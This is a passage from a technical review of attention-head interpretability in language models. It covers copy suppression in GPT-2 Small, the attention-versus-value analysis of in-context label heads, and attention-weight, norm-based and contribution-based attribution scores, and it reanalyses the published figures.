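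*ReDeEP* (2024) uses the sum of the diagonal to estimate whether most eigenvalues are positive, because finding the eigenvalues directly takes a lot of compute for large models. The estimate fails in both of these cases. That compute is avoidable, because the full table has the same nonzero eigenvalues as W_O W_U W_E W_V, a matrix only as wide as the head.

### How well OV tables predict what heads write

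In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) examined the OV table of every head in six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B. They looked for 20 relations, such as country to capital. A head's score for a relation is the share of word pairs in which the second word is among the top few entries in the first word's row of the table.

To check these scores, they ran prompts like "This is a document about England" and looked at which tokens each head promoted at the last word. They did this once with the head forced to attend only to that word, and once with its natural attention pattern. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation with the table's scores for country to capital was 0.85 both times. For word to last letter, it was 0.67 with forced attention and 0.36 with natural attention. The table describes what a head writes once it attends to a word,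 so it can predict less well when the head is free to attend elsewhere.

Pythia 12B named capitals with 97% accuracy. Removing the heads that scored highest for the relation reduced accuracy to zero, while removing randomly chosen heads reduced it only to 95%, so the model does use these effects. But the tables also show 25 heads in GPT-2 Small that copy or suppress names and that earlier work had not found in the model's mechanism for choosing between two names. A head may therefore be able to copy names without doing so on a given task.

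Between 20% and 36% of the heads that Elhelo and Geva could classify had at least one suppressive relation, in which attending to a word lowers the logit of the related word.

### Head 7 of layer 10

The fullest early account of a single attention head describes a suppressive head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7). After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression, and they used the head's weights to test both the attention to the earlier token and the lowering of its logit.

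The OV half determines how attending to a token changes that token's own logit. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token was among the ten that the head lowered most, and for 98.86% it was among the 5% lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The pattern also held on real text, where the attended token was among the ten most suppressed for 78.24% of the position pairs with more than 10% attention between them. Often the head lowered a closely related token most, such as "prison" when it attended to "prisons".

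To test the QK half, the researchers used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a model about to predict that token, and effective embeddings as the keys. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the token's own. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head could simply have been matching similar words. As a control, the researchers used effective embeddings for the queries too, and the match became much weaker. The head therefore responds to the token that the model is predicting rather than to the one it has just read.

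The third test kept only the proposed mechanism and deleted the rest of the head's direct effect. On the OV side, the researchers reduced each position's value-output vector to the part that lowers the logit of the token there. On the QK side, they kept only the 5% of positions whose tokens the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the contributions of all others with averages. They then measured how far the model's output distribution moved, as a KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), and compared it with the movement when the head's whole direct effect was replaced by its average:

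effect explained = 1 − (divergence with the mechanism kept / divergence with the head averaged out)

| What the ablation restricts | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| OV side only | 81.1% |
| QK side only | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Each percentage measures how much of the head's effect remains under one restriction, so the percentages don't divide that effect between the pattern and the values. The QK restriction also leaves the head's real attention weights unchanged at the positions it keeps. Many other late heads scored above 50% under one restriction alone, so the individual figures are less impressive than they look. The result also depends on how the effect is measured. The mechanism accounted for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases in loss could not cancel.

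A stricter test recomputed the attention scores using only the part of the query that points along each earlier token's unembedding vector. This recovered just 25% of the head's effect. Adding related words, along with a learned scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary, raised that to 61%. The QK table correctly predicts the direction of the effect but predicts its size poorly. McDougall and colleagues therefore do not claim to explain exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a token.

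### Why the pattern decides when suppression happens

If a head's OV map lowers the logit of any token the head attends to, the attention pattern determines only when this happens. In one test prompt, John and Mary go to a store, and the prompt ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The correct answer is "John". Earlier heads, known as name movers, copy "John" to the last position. L10H7 then attends to "John" and lowers its logit, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

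Suppose the value score for "John" over "Mary" is −3 at "John" and +3 at "Mary". With attention weights of 0.5 on "John" and 0.1 on "Mary", the head contributes −1.2. If something at the last position changes the weights to 0.2 each, the head contributes zero. The vectors at the names are the same in both runs, so the rise of 1.2 comes entirely from the change in the attention pattern.

McDougall and colleagues replaced the input L10H7 receives from the name movers with activations from prompts with other names. L10H7's attention to the two names became almost equal, with a gap of 0.08.

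To see where the original gap came from, they split the difference in attention score between the names:

Δs = q W_QK (k_John − k_Mary)

In this formula, q is the residual-stream vector that the head reads at the last position, and k is the one it reads at each name's first mention. Each is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so Δs is a sum with one term for each pair of components. The largest terms paired two name movers, heads 6 and 9 of layer 9, on the query side with the first MLP layer on the key side, which fits copy suppression. The researchers then split each name mover's output into a part along the unembedding vector of "John" and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part mattered slightly more, and they could not say what it represents. This calculation needs a recorded query as well as the weights.

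GPT-2 Small's backup heads reach a similar result to the suppressing heads with both signs reversed: they copy names, but attend less to a name when the name movers are already predicting it. If the name movers are missing, the backup heads copy more and the suppressing heads suppress less, and both changes favour the right answer.

Models other than GPT-2 also suppress attended tokens. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several correct answers and found that attention to answers already given lowers their logits in later layers. Most heads in the study both promoted and suppressed tokens, so a head's attention to an earlier answer is not enough to determine the sign of its effect.

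Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, traced how a suppressing head developed during the training of Pythia 160M. Early in training, the model preferred the repeated name and chose correctly only 32% of the time. The head that later suppresses this name gave it less than 1% of its attention and barely lowered its logit. Both the attention and the effect on the logit grew as the model recovered. But with so little attention, the head would have had almost no effect even if its OV map had been fully formed, so these measurements don't establish whether the attention pattern or the OV map developed late. Inserting the head's mature parameters into early checkpoints of three models produced 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement, but this doesn't separate the two either. An OV table computed at the early checkpoint would show whether the OV map had already formed.

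### What a label such as "copying head" leaves out

L10H7 has one main role across ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking whether other heads also have a single main role, and applies it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool collects the passages on which a head is most active and breaks attention scores and outputs down into features, which are directions in the model's activations that represent recognisable concepts.

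Earlier work had found that one head chooses the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages where it was most active contained such a question. On a broad range of text, it helped the model repeat parts of the context, such as sentiment labels and the names of speakers in a dialogue. In the examples examined, its OV side always copied whatever the head attended to. Its QK side used different features each time to match content marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce it. Luger and colleagues suspect that this is one general behaviour, but they had looked at only a handful of examples.

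Another head in the same model attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because the query and the key share an "ee" sound, and then copies the line break. The label "copying head" would fit both heads, but it describes only their OV maps, not how the heads differ.

A head's label can also be too narrow. One head known for measuring the width of a line of text also joins the two halves of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. These behaviours form separate clusters in its queries, keys and outputs. The head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, a limit that would be hard to guess from the examples.

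In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer model into simple pieces. The pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads, so the head may not be the right unit to label.

Token tables also cannot predict attention that depends on information earlier heads have moved into a token's position. In a passage about Zambia, another head in *HeadVis* gave 87% of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had moved information about Zambia into that position. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell to 8%.

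### The same matrices in both runs

The weights are identical in any two runs of a model, so they can't show whether the attention pattern or the value output changed between runs. A copying head might have a value score of +4 for "Paris" over "Rome" wherever "Paris" appears, and −4 wherever "Rome" does. In one pair of prompts, both words stay in place and all the attention moves from "Paris" to "Rome". In another pair, the head attends to the same position, but the word there changes from "Paris" to "Rome". The head's contribution falls by 8 in both cases. The OV table is the same for both, even though the first fall is a pattern term and the second is a value term.

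Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split the QK matrix of each head in GPT-2 Small into 64 simple parts. On a given prompt, 20 or fewer of these usually account for a head's attention score, and often only two or three do. Which parts matter depends on the input, so even this finer reading of the matrix does not show in advance which ones will matter on a given prompt.

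The weights can rule out explanations. If the value-output vectors at all the positions a head attends to have the same score for "foo" over "bar", moving attention among those positions cannot change the head's direct contribution to that score. An OV table can suggest in advance where this holds, provided those positions still mainly represent their own tokens.

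## What recorded activations show when in-context labels are reversed

Yu and Ananiadou recorded activations on prompts that teach a model two arbitrary labels, and on the same prompts with the labels reversed, to find out whether a head's attention pattern or its values had changed. They concluded that the model's answer changes because its attention changes. Attention to each label does change in their data, but how much of this counts as a change of pattern depends on how one groups the positions.

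### The prompts and the twelve heads

The sentences came from five classification datasets: Financial Phrasebank (financial news), AG News (news topics), Amazon reviews, ETHOS (hate speech) and SST2 (film reviews). The models were Llama-7B and GPT-J. Each prompt has four labelled sentences followed by an unlabelled one, S4:

S0: bar S1: bar S2: foo S3: foo S4:

S0 and S1 belong to one class and the other three to the second class, so the right answer is "foo". Exchanging the labels makes "bar" right:

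S0: foo S1: foo S2: bar S3: bar S4:

Yu and Ananiadou ranked deep-layer heads by importance using two measures. The first was the accuracy lost when they set the head's parameters to zero. The second was how much the head's output, added to its layer's input, raised the log-probability of the predicted label. In each model, six heads that promote "foo" and six that promote "bar" ranked in the top ten on both measures. These twelve heads are about 1% of the heads in Llama and 3% of those in GPT-J.

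| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy when "foo" is right | Accuracy when "bar" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama | six foo heads | 0.01% | 99.2% |
| Llama | six bar heads | 99.3% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J | none | 81.4% | 94.1% |
| GPT-J | six foo heads | 10.6% | 99.9% |
| GPT-J | six bar heads | 98.9% | 51.4% |

The paper's main result is a drop in accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. The 24.4% is an average over the four cases in which the removed heads promote the right label, so each case removes only six of the twelve heads. In the other four cases, accuracy rises to between 98.9% and 99.9%. Removing the heads that promote one label therefore shifts the model's answers towards the other. Without its foo heads, Llama averages 49.6% over the two kinds of prompt, which is what it would score by always answering "bar". Without its bar heads, it still averages 67%.

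So these heads supply much of the evidence for each label. But setting a head to zero removes both its attention pattern and its values, so the drop in accuracy can't show which one matters.

### Why a head favours its label

For prompts where "foo" is correct, Yu and Ananiadou recorded the attention and the value scores at the label positions, and the product of the two. A positive score favours "foo". The attention figures must be totals over the two label positions, since 0.742 at each would add up to more than one.

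| Heads and positions | Attention | Value score | Product of these averages | Reported weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, foo heads at "foo" | 0.742 | 0.613 | 0.455 | 0.306 |
| Llama, foo heads at "bar" | 0.047 | −0.574 | −0.027 | −0.038 |
| Llama, bar heads at "foo" | 0.369 | −0.075 | −0.028 | −0.034 |
| Llama, bar heads at "bar" | 0.195 | −0.658 | −0.128 | −0.118 |
| GPT-J, foo heads at "foo" | 0.540 | 0.958 | 0.517 | 0.268 |
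| GPT-J, foo heads at "bar" | 0.037 | 0.099 | 0.004 | −0.006 |
| GPT-J, bar heads at "foo" | 0.219 | −0.253 | −0.055 | −0.060 |
| GPT-J, bar heads at "bar" | 0.203 | −1.656 | −0.336 | −0.188 |

(The last column is the mean of the paper's figures for the five datasets.)

Llama's bar heads give nearly twice as much attention to the "foo" positions as to the "bar" positions, but they promote "bar". Their average value scores are negative at both sets of positions, and much more negative at "bar". The "bar" positions receive about a third of the attention that goes to labels but account for 78% of these heads' preference. Judging by these averages, moving attention between the labels would strengthen or weaken the preference but not reverse it.

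In Llama's foo heads, by contrast, the value scores at "foo" and "bar" are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign. The side these heads favour therefore depends on where they attend, and they attend to "foo" about sixteen times as much as to "bar". Yu and Ananiadou likewise say that the query and key matrices matter more than the values in Llama's foo heads, that both matter in GPT-J's foo heads, and that the values matter more in the bar heads of both models.

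In Llama's bar heads, about 44% of attention goes to positions other than the labels. This attention hardly affects the choice between the two answers, because the label positions supply 99.1% of the heads' total score.

### What changes when the labels are reversed

The paper's main evidence is how each quantity changes between the prompt where "foo" is right and the one where "bar" is right. The percentages measure changes in absolute value, so an increase means a score moved further from zero.

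| Heads and positions | Weighted score | Value score | Attention | Weighted change implied by the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, foo heads at "foo" | −12.1% | +26.5% | −21.8% | −1.1% |
| Llama, foo heads at "bar" | +54.4% | −21.4% | +124.8% | +76.7% |
| Llama, bar heads at "foo" | −47.9% | +41.8% | −44.4% | −21.2% |
| Llama, bar heads at "bar" | +47.2% | −10.5% | +91.4% | +71.3% |
| GPT-J, foo heads at "foo" | −40.4% | +13.9% | −43.0% | −35.1% |
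| GPT-J, foo heads at "bar" | +408.5% | +32.0% | +237.8% | +345.9% |
| GPT-J, bar heads at "foo" | −51.7% | +44.2% | −46.1% | −22.3% |
| GPT-J, bar heads at "bar" | +55.1% | −17.6% | +86.0% | +53.3% |

The weighted score moves in the same direction as attention in all eight rows, but in the same direction as the value score in only one, for GPT-J's foo heads at "bar". From this, Yu and Ananiadou hypothesise that changed attention is the primary cause of the changed prediction. On their project page, they more strongly call it the "root reason".

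Value scores therefore explain why Llama's bar heads favour "bar" at all, but not why that preference grows. The preference grows along with the heads' attention to "bar".

The agreement in direction is consistent, but it doesn't give each factor's share of the change. For one head, one position and one prompt, the weighted score is exactly the attention times the value score. That doesn't hold for averages over heads and prompts, because heads with high attention may have unusually high or low value scores. In the last column, for example, the averages for Llama's foo heads at "foo" imply almost no change, but the weighted score fell by 12%. In the level table, the average value score and average weighted score for GPT-J's foo heads at "bar" have opposite signs, which is impossible for a single head on a single prompt. Dividing the change exactly would require calculating the attention,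 value and interaction terms for each head and prompt before averaging.

The percentages also make some small changes look large. The 408.5% rise starts from a weighted score of about −0.006, so it is only a few hundredths of a logit. The 40.4% fall in GPT-J's foo heads at "foo" is about four times as large in absolute terms.

### Grouping positions by label or by place

Reversing the labels leaves every sentence where it was. Yu and Ananiadou group positions by label, so their "foo" positions are the last two demonstrations in one prompt and the first two in the other. Applying their percentages to their averages gives the approximate attention after the reversal, which one can then regroup by place:

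| Heads | Last two demonstrations, before → after | First two demonstrations, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, foo heads | 0.742 → 0.106 | 0.047 → 0.580 |
| Llama, bar heads | 0.369 → 0.373 | 0.195 → 0.205 |
| GPT-J, foo heads | 0.540 → 0.125 | 0.037 → 0.308 |
| GPT-J, bar heads | 0.219 → 0.378 | 0.203 → 0.118 |

The attention that Llama's bar heads give to each position hardly changes when the labels are reversed. Their attention is about 0.37 on the last two demonstrations and 0.20 on the first two, whichever labels appear there. The large changes reported for these heads (44% less attention to "foo", 91% more to "bar") arise because the labels swapped positions while the attention pattern stayed nearly constant.

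The midpoint split makes the difference plain. Using the averages for Llama's bar heads:

| Positions matched by | Pattern | Values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | −0.10 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Place | −0.01 | −0.08 | −0.09 |

The sizes are unreliable because multiplying averages doesn't generally give the average of the products. The reported weighted scores imply a total closer to −0.04. Still, the same recordings support the conclusion that the attention pattern changed if matched one way, and that the value outputs changed if matched the other way.

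The foo heads shift their attention between positions, mostly following the word "foo". When "bar" is the right answer, Llama's foo heads still give 0.58 of their attention to the "foo" positions and only 0.11 to the "bar" positions, although S4 now belongs with the "bar" sentences. GPT-J's foo heads do the same less strongly. These heads promote "foo" on both kinds of prompt, but less when "foo" is the wrong answer.

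This complicates the mechanism that Yu and Ananiadou propose. In their account, early layers move information about each sentence into the label after it. The query and key matrices then act as "two towers", a term for a pair of encoders trained to measure how similar two inputs are. The query matrix encodes S4, the key matrix encodes each demonstration, and the head brings in more of a demonstration's label when the two match closely. But the foo heads attend to "foo" when it is wrong, which suggests that their keys also depend heavily on the label itself.

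### Similarity and recency

Reversing the labels also changes which label is nearest to S4. In the main prompts, the right label is always the one on the last two demonstrations, so a model that repeated the last label would score 100%. Attention to "foo" could therefore fall after the reversal because the "foo" sentences no longer resemble S4, or because they are now further away.

Yu and Ananiadou's own test of recency bias (a tendency to prefer labels near the end of the prompt) bears on this. They moved whole demonstrations and kept each sentence with its label:

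| Prompt | Right answer | Sentences labelled "foo" |
|---|---|---|
| S0: bar S1: bar S2: foo S3: foo S4: | foo | same class as S4, near |
| S0: foo S1: foo S2: bar S3: bar S4: | bar | different class, far |
| S2: foo S3: foo S0: bar S1: bar S4: | foo | same class as S4, far |

The first and third prompts differ only in order. From the first to the third, attention to "foo" in the foo heads fell and attention to "bar" in the bar heads rose in both models, as they did when the labels were reversed. Recency could therefore account for part of the main result. Comparing the second prompt with the third would isolate similarity, since the labels come in the same order in both.

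The order of the in-context examples also has a large effect on accuracy. Yu and Ananiadou tested four orders, all with "foo" as the right answer, two ending in "foo" and two in "bar". A model that always repeated the last label would have accuracies of 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The actual standard deviation averages 0.31 for Llama and 0.38 for GPT-J, so the 87.6% accuracy on the main prompts depends a good deal on their favourable order.

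Yu and Ananiadou attribute recency bias to how position enters the attention scores. Llama and GPT-J encode position by rotating queries and keys inside each head, so its effect can be removed from selected heads. When the researchers removed it from the twelve heads, attention to near positions fell and attention to far ones rose. They trace the remaining difference between the two orders to earlier layers.

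As a correction, they recomputed the twelve heads' outputs without the position term, which they compare to adding a shortcut from each head to the final vector. The spread of attention across the four orders shrank by 40.1% in Llama and 37.7% in GPT-J. The spread of accuracy shrank by only 23.4% and 10.6%, or 17% on average, so most of the sensitivity to order remained. This correction comes closest to changing only the attention pattern, because position doesn't enter the values directly. For the label reversal, no run changed only the pattern. Patching the pattern from one prompt into the other would test the main claim directly.

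### Majority-label bias

Models also tend to choose whichever label has more demonstrations. Yu and Ananiadou tested this by deleting the last demonstration, which leaves two "bar" sentences and one "foo" sentence. In both models, total attention to "foo" fell in the foo heads, and attention to "bar" rose in the bar heads.

This fits their hypothesis, but most of it would follow from the softmax alone. Suppose a foo head puts 0.371 of its attention on each of two "foo" positions and 0.047 on all the "bar" positions together, roughly the averages for Llama. If one "foo" position disappears and no other score changes, the remaining weights all grow by the same factor. Total attention to "foo" falls from 0.742 to 0.59, and total attention to "bar" rises from 0.047 to 0.075. This would happen even if the head's scores didn't depend on similarity.

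The paper's correction multiplies the weighted value-output vectors at the positions of the label with fewer demonstrations by a small factor and adds the result to the final vector. The factor is 0.03 times the ratio of the larger number of demonstrations to the smaller, or 0.04 for four demonstrations against three. The researchers tested it on balanced prompts with two to four demonstrations per label, deleting a "foo" demonstration in one version and a "bar" demonstration in another. They then added up how far accuracy moved in the two versions. With the correction, this sum fell on average from about 14 percentage points to 10 for Llama (a reported reduction of 29.1%) and from about 5 to 4 for GPT-J (14.9%). The paper reports an overall reduction of 22%. On GPT-J with Financial Phrasebank, the correction made the bias worse.

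The method scales up the product of the attention weight and the value-output vector without taking attention from other positions, although the paper describes this as enlarging attention. It would be just as likely to succeed if the rarer label needed larger value-output vectors rather than more attention.

### Later studies of in-context labels

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) separated keys from values at the label positions. They studied three models of three to four billion parameters, on prompts with up to twelve labelled examples. They measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (natural-log units).

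Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, while leaving the sentences unchanged, moved the measure by −7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B. Patching only the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 from the exchanged prompt into a run of the original prompt reproduced 86% of this effect. For the eight heads that picked out matching labels most sharply, patching the values moved the measure by −2.16 nats, while patching the keys moved it by +0.56 nats, in the opposite direction.

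Replacing one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class, without changing its label, gave the opposite result. On prompts with six demonstrations, this replacement changed the measure by −2.87 nats. Patching the same eight heads' keys changed it by −0.55 nats, and patching their values changed it by +0.10. In a control, replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length changed the measure by only +0.08. So the label's identity affects the answer mainly through the values, while the class of the sentence before it does so mainly through the keys.

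The result for exchanged labels can be reconciled with Yu and Ananiadou's because Gao and Gao's patches match positions by place. When labels are exchanged, the sentences that resemble the query stay where they were, so a head that keeps attending to them now attends to "bar" where it used to attend to "foo". This is a change in values if positions are matched by place, but a shift of attention from "foo" to "bar" if they are matched by label. Llama-7B's bar heads fit this description well, since their attention to each place is nearly constant.

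Gao and Gao's patches are a limited test of attention patterns. Replacing the keys at label positions leaves the query unchanged, so it changes the pattern only through those keys. The patches also span several layers, so they change what later heads read, and their effects are larger than the heads' direct contributions.

Gao and Gao find the same recency bias in attention, along with heads that counteract it. Attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label position to the last, which gives the last position about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first, other things being equal. Another 24 heads, which they call brakes, push the prediction away from the most recent label. Replacing the brakes' outputs with their averages raised the measure by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, and left the model preferring whichever label came last. This intervention acts on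 whole heads, so it doesn't show whether the brakes work by changing where they attend or what they output.

Three other studies from 2026 also intervene on whole heads or whole attention layers. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models several examples of an arithmetic operation and corrupted one of them. This lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across their two tasks. When the corrupted example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the wrong answer followed the corrupted operation 81% of the time.

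Jiao and colleagues scored heads by multiplying the attention to a demonstration by the relative change in the head's output when that demonstration is corrupted. Attention and output change were only weakly correlated. Removing eight high-scoring heads improved Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on corrupted prompts by a relative 11%, but no removal improved Qwen3-4B by more than 2%. A head's output can change through its attention weights or its values, so the score does not separate the two.

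*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tests an extreme case of majority-label bias. When all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", six models chose "dog" for descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Adding one correct "dog" demonstration just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but placing the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect.

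With assorted nonsense labels, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the demonstrated labels and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu interprets this as labels overriding meaning. That inference is weaker than it looks, because in a related four-way task the correct word gets no more than 0.2% even without demonstrations.

To locate the cause in Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the outputs of three attention layers with their outputs on a balanced prompt. This recovered 98.4% of the lost probability of "dog". Replacing the outputs of four individual heads recovered 87.6%. These replacements combine the effects of attention patterns and values. But if every label is "cat", shifting attention among the labels can't bring in information from a "dog" label. So when the two prompts are compared position by position, the values at some label positions must differ, whether or not the attention patterns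 do.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studies rules instead of class labels. The model sees groups of three arbitrary words in which the third repeats either the first or the second, and must complete a new group. For the rule that repeats the first word, Gemma 2-2B is right 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. Mostly the same heads matter as examples are added, and their measured effects grow up to eightfold.

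Inserting those heads' outputs from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. In a prompt with no examples, inserting the outputs of 16 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, while random heads had no such effect. Wessel concludes that examples strengthen a mechanism that already exists in the weights. Each inserted output replaces everything the head has gathered from the positions it attends to, so the strengthening could come from stronger attention to the relevant words, stronger vectors at those words, or both.

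## Whether attention weights alone predict a position's effect

People often read a plot of attention weights as a plot of influence, so that a position with a large weight counts as important. The activations from the same run allow two other scores, which also use the value-output vector uⱼ:

attention-only score = aⱼ

norm-based score = aⱼ‖uⱼ‖

direction-based score = aⱼ(uⱼ · r)

Here ‖uⱼ‖ is the length of the vector and r is a direction the analyst chooses. If r is the answer direction D, the direction-based score is aⱼmⱼ, the position's direct contribution to the logit difference. If r points along the head's output, the score measures how much the position adds to that output.

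The scores can rank positions differently. Take an invented head whose vectors have two entries, the first of which lies along the answer direction:

| Position | Weight | Value-output vector | Weight × length | Share of the output | Along the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | (0.5, 0) | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.3 | (0, 4) | 1.20 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (6, 0) | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

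Position 1 has the largest weight, position 2 has the largest norm-based score, and position 3 contributes most toward the answer. The head's output is (0.9, 1.2). Position 2 supplies 64% of it but has no direct effect on the choice between the two answers, because its vector is perpendicular to D.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. Their firmest conclusions were about LSTMs (recurrent networks that read a text word by word) with a single attention layer before the output. They either shuffled a trained model's attention weights or searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. In both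 tests, they changed the attention weights aⱼ and held the vectors fixed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that such alternatives are easy to find. An average film review in one of the datasets has 179 tokens, and a two-way classifier in effect reduces each token to one number before taking the weighted sum. The 179 weights only have to add up to one and give the right weighted sum, so many different sets of weights would work. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that the search detached the weights from the trained parameters that compute them. It treated each text separately, so no single model had produced the alternative weights.

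They therefore trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. On film reviews, one imitator had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, even though its attention was clearly different. But when a simpler network that processed each word separately used an imitator's weights, its F1 was only 0.700, compared with 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.863 with equal weights. Trained attention does carry information about which words matter, even though many other patterns would give the same prediction.

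The attention pattern also matters more for some tasks than for others. Training with equal attention on every word lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for classifying news. Both papers changed the attention weights, but neither measured the vectors that the weights multiply.

### Adding the length of the vector

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues introduced a norm-based score that accounts for the length of each position's value-output vector as well as its attention weight. Many heads in BERT give large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but its value-output vectors are short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Clark and colleagues had earlier suggested that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add.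 The short vectors would explain their finding that changing these weights hardly affected BERT's predictions.

BERT also discounts common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vectors and 0.06 with its attention weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues used either attention weights or norm-based scores from a German-to-English translation model to guess which German word corresponded to each English word. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with norm-based scores. These rates measure disagreement with reference alignments. Neither this test nor the BERT analysis removed anything from a model to see whether the prediction changed.

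Length also ignores cancellation, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both get high scores even if they add up to zero. Ferrando and colleagues instead used each position's contribution to a logit difference. They traced this contribution back to the input words because positions in later layers hold a mixture of words. For example, if a position adds 10 to a logit and half of its content comes from "upon", then "upon" gets 5.

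The test used sentences where a grammatical rule determines the right word, such as a verb that must agree with its subject. The score ranked the decisive earlier word higher than gradients or word deletion did. That shows the score agrees with grammar, but the model may not rely on the word that the rule depends on. Deleting a word is an intervention, so where its result disagrees with the rule, the model may be using other cues.

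### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, tested a direction-based score by intervention. It measures each position's share of the output o:

cⱼ = aⱼ(uⱼ · o) / ‖o‖² = aⱼ × (‖uⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(uⱼ, o)

A negative share means that the position's vector opposes the output. In the experiments, o is the output of the whole attention layer, so the shares sum to one across all heads and positions. A head that adds little to this output therefore gets small shares, however concentrated its attention is.

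Cunningham and Cirone ranked the tokens within each head by the size of their average score over all later positions. They set the value-output vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. If a ranking is good, removing the top tokens should worsen predictions a lot, and removing the bottom ones should worsen them only a little. On maths problems, contribution weights did best at every removal rate in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and raw attention weights did worst. Including the vectors' direction improved the ranking more than including their length did.

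This result is not guaranteed. Zeroing one position's vector changes the head's output by a vector of length aⱼ‖uⱼ‖, which is the norm-based score. But when you zero many vectors at once, their components along the output add up, while their perpendicular components tend to cancel. Over all positions and heads, the perpendicular components sum to zero.

A regression on Llama-3.1-8B shows how well parts of the formula predict the full contribution weight. The figures are shares of variance:

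| Predictor | First position | Later positions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Weight × relative length | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Weight × cosine | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.73 | 0.02 |

At later positions, the attention weight accounts for slightly less than half of the variance in the contribution weight, and the other two factors predict almost nothing without it. At the first position, the attention weight is nearly useless as a predictor. The regression concerns only the contribution weight, which is by definition the product of the three factors. The evidence about the model's predictions comes from the removal tests.

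### Attention sinks

The first position behaves differently because it is usually an attention sink, a token that gets a lot of attention regardless of the text. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 71% of attention on average but has a contribution weight of only 14%. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures are 63% and 24%. The paper lists the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter Llama as for Llama-3.1-8B, so one of those two rows may be a copying error.

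The usual explanation is that sinks have short vectors, so attending to them does almost nothing. Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks also suppress other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's vector has an average cosine of about −0.2 with the vectors of later tokens, which have a cosine of about +0.2 with one another. Many small weights on irrelevant tokens would therefore add up to a contribution in a shared direction, which the sink counteracts.

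They model the length of a head's output as

‖o‖² ≈ α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²

where α is the weight on the sink, s is the length of its vector, κ is the length of the weighted average of the other vectors, and γ is the dot product of that average with the sink's vector. With invented values of s = 1, κ = 2 and γ = −0.4, the output is shortest when the sink has 76% of the attention. Its length there is 0.81, and it rises to 1 if the sink takes everything.

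Cunningham and Cirone observe a minimum of this kind in Llama and attribute it to the sink's opposition to other tokens. Opposition deepens the minimum but isn't needed to produce it. If γ is zero, the output is still shortest at 80%, with a length of 0.89.

They also shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, and predictions became steadily worse, so the vector matters despite being short. This doesn't establish that suppression is the reason, since predictions could also get worse because the change removes a constant that later layers were trained to use.

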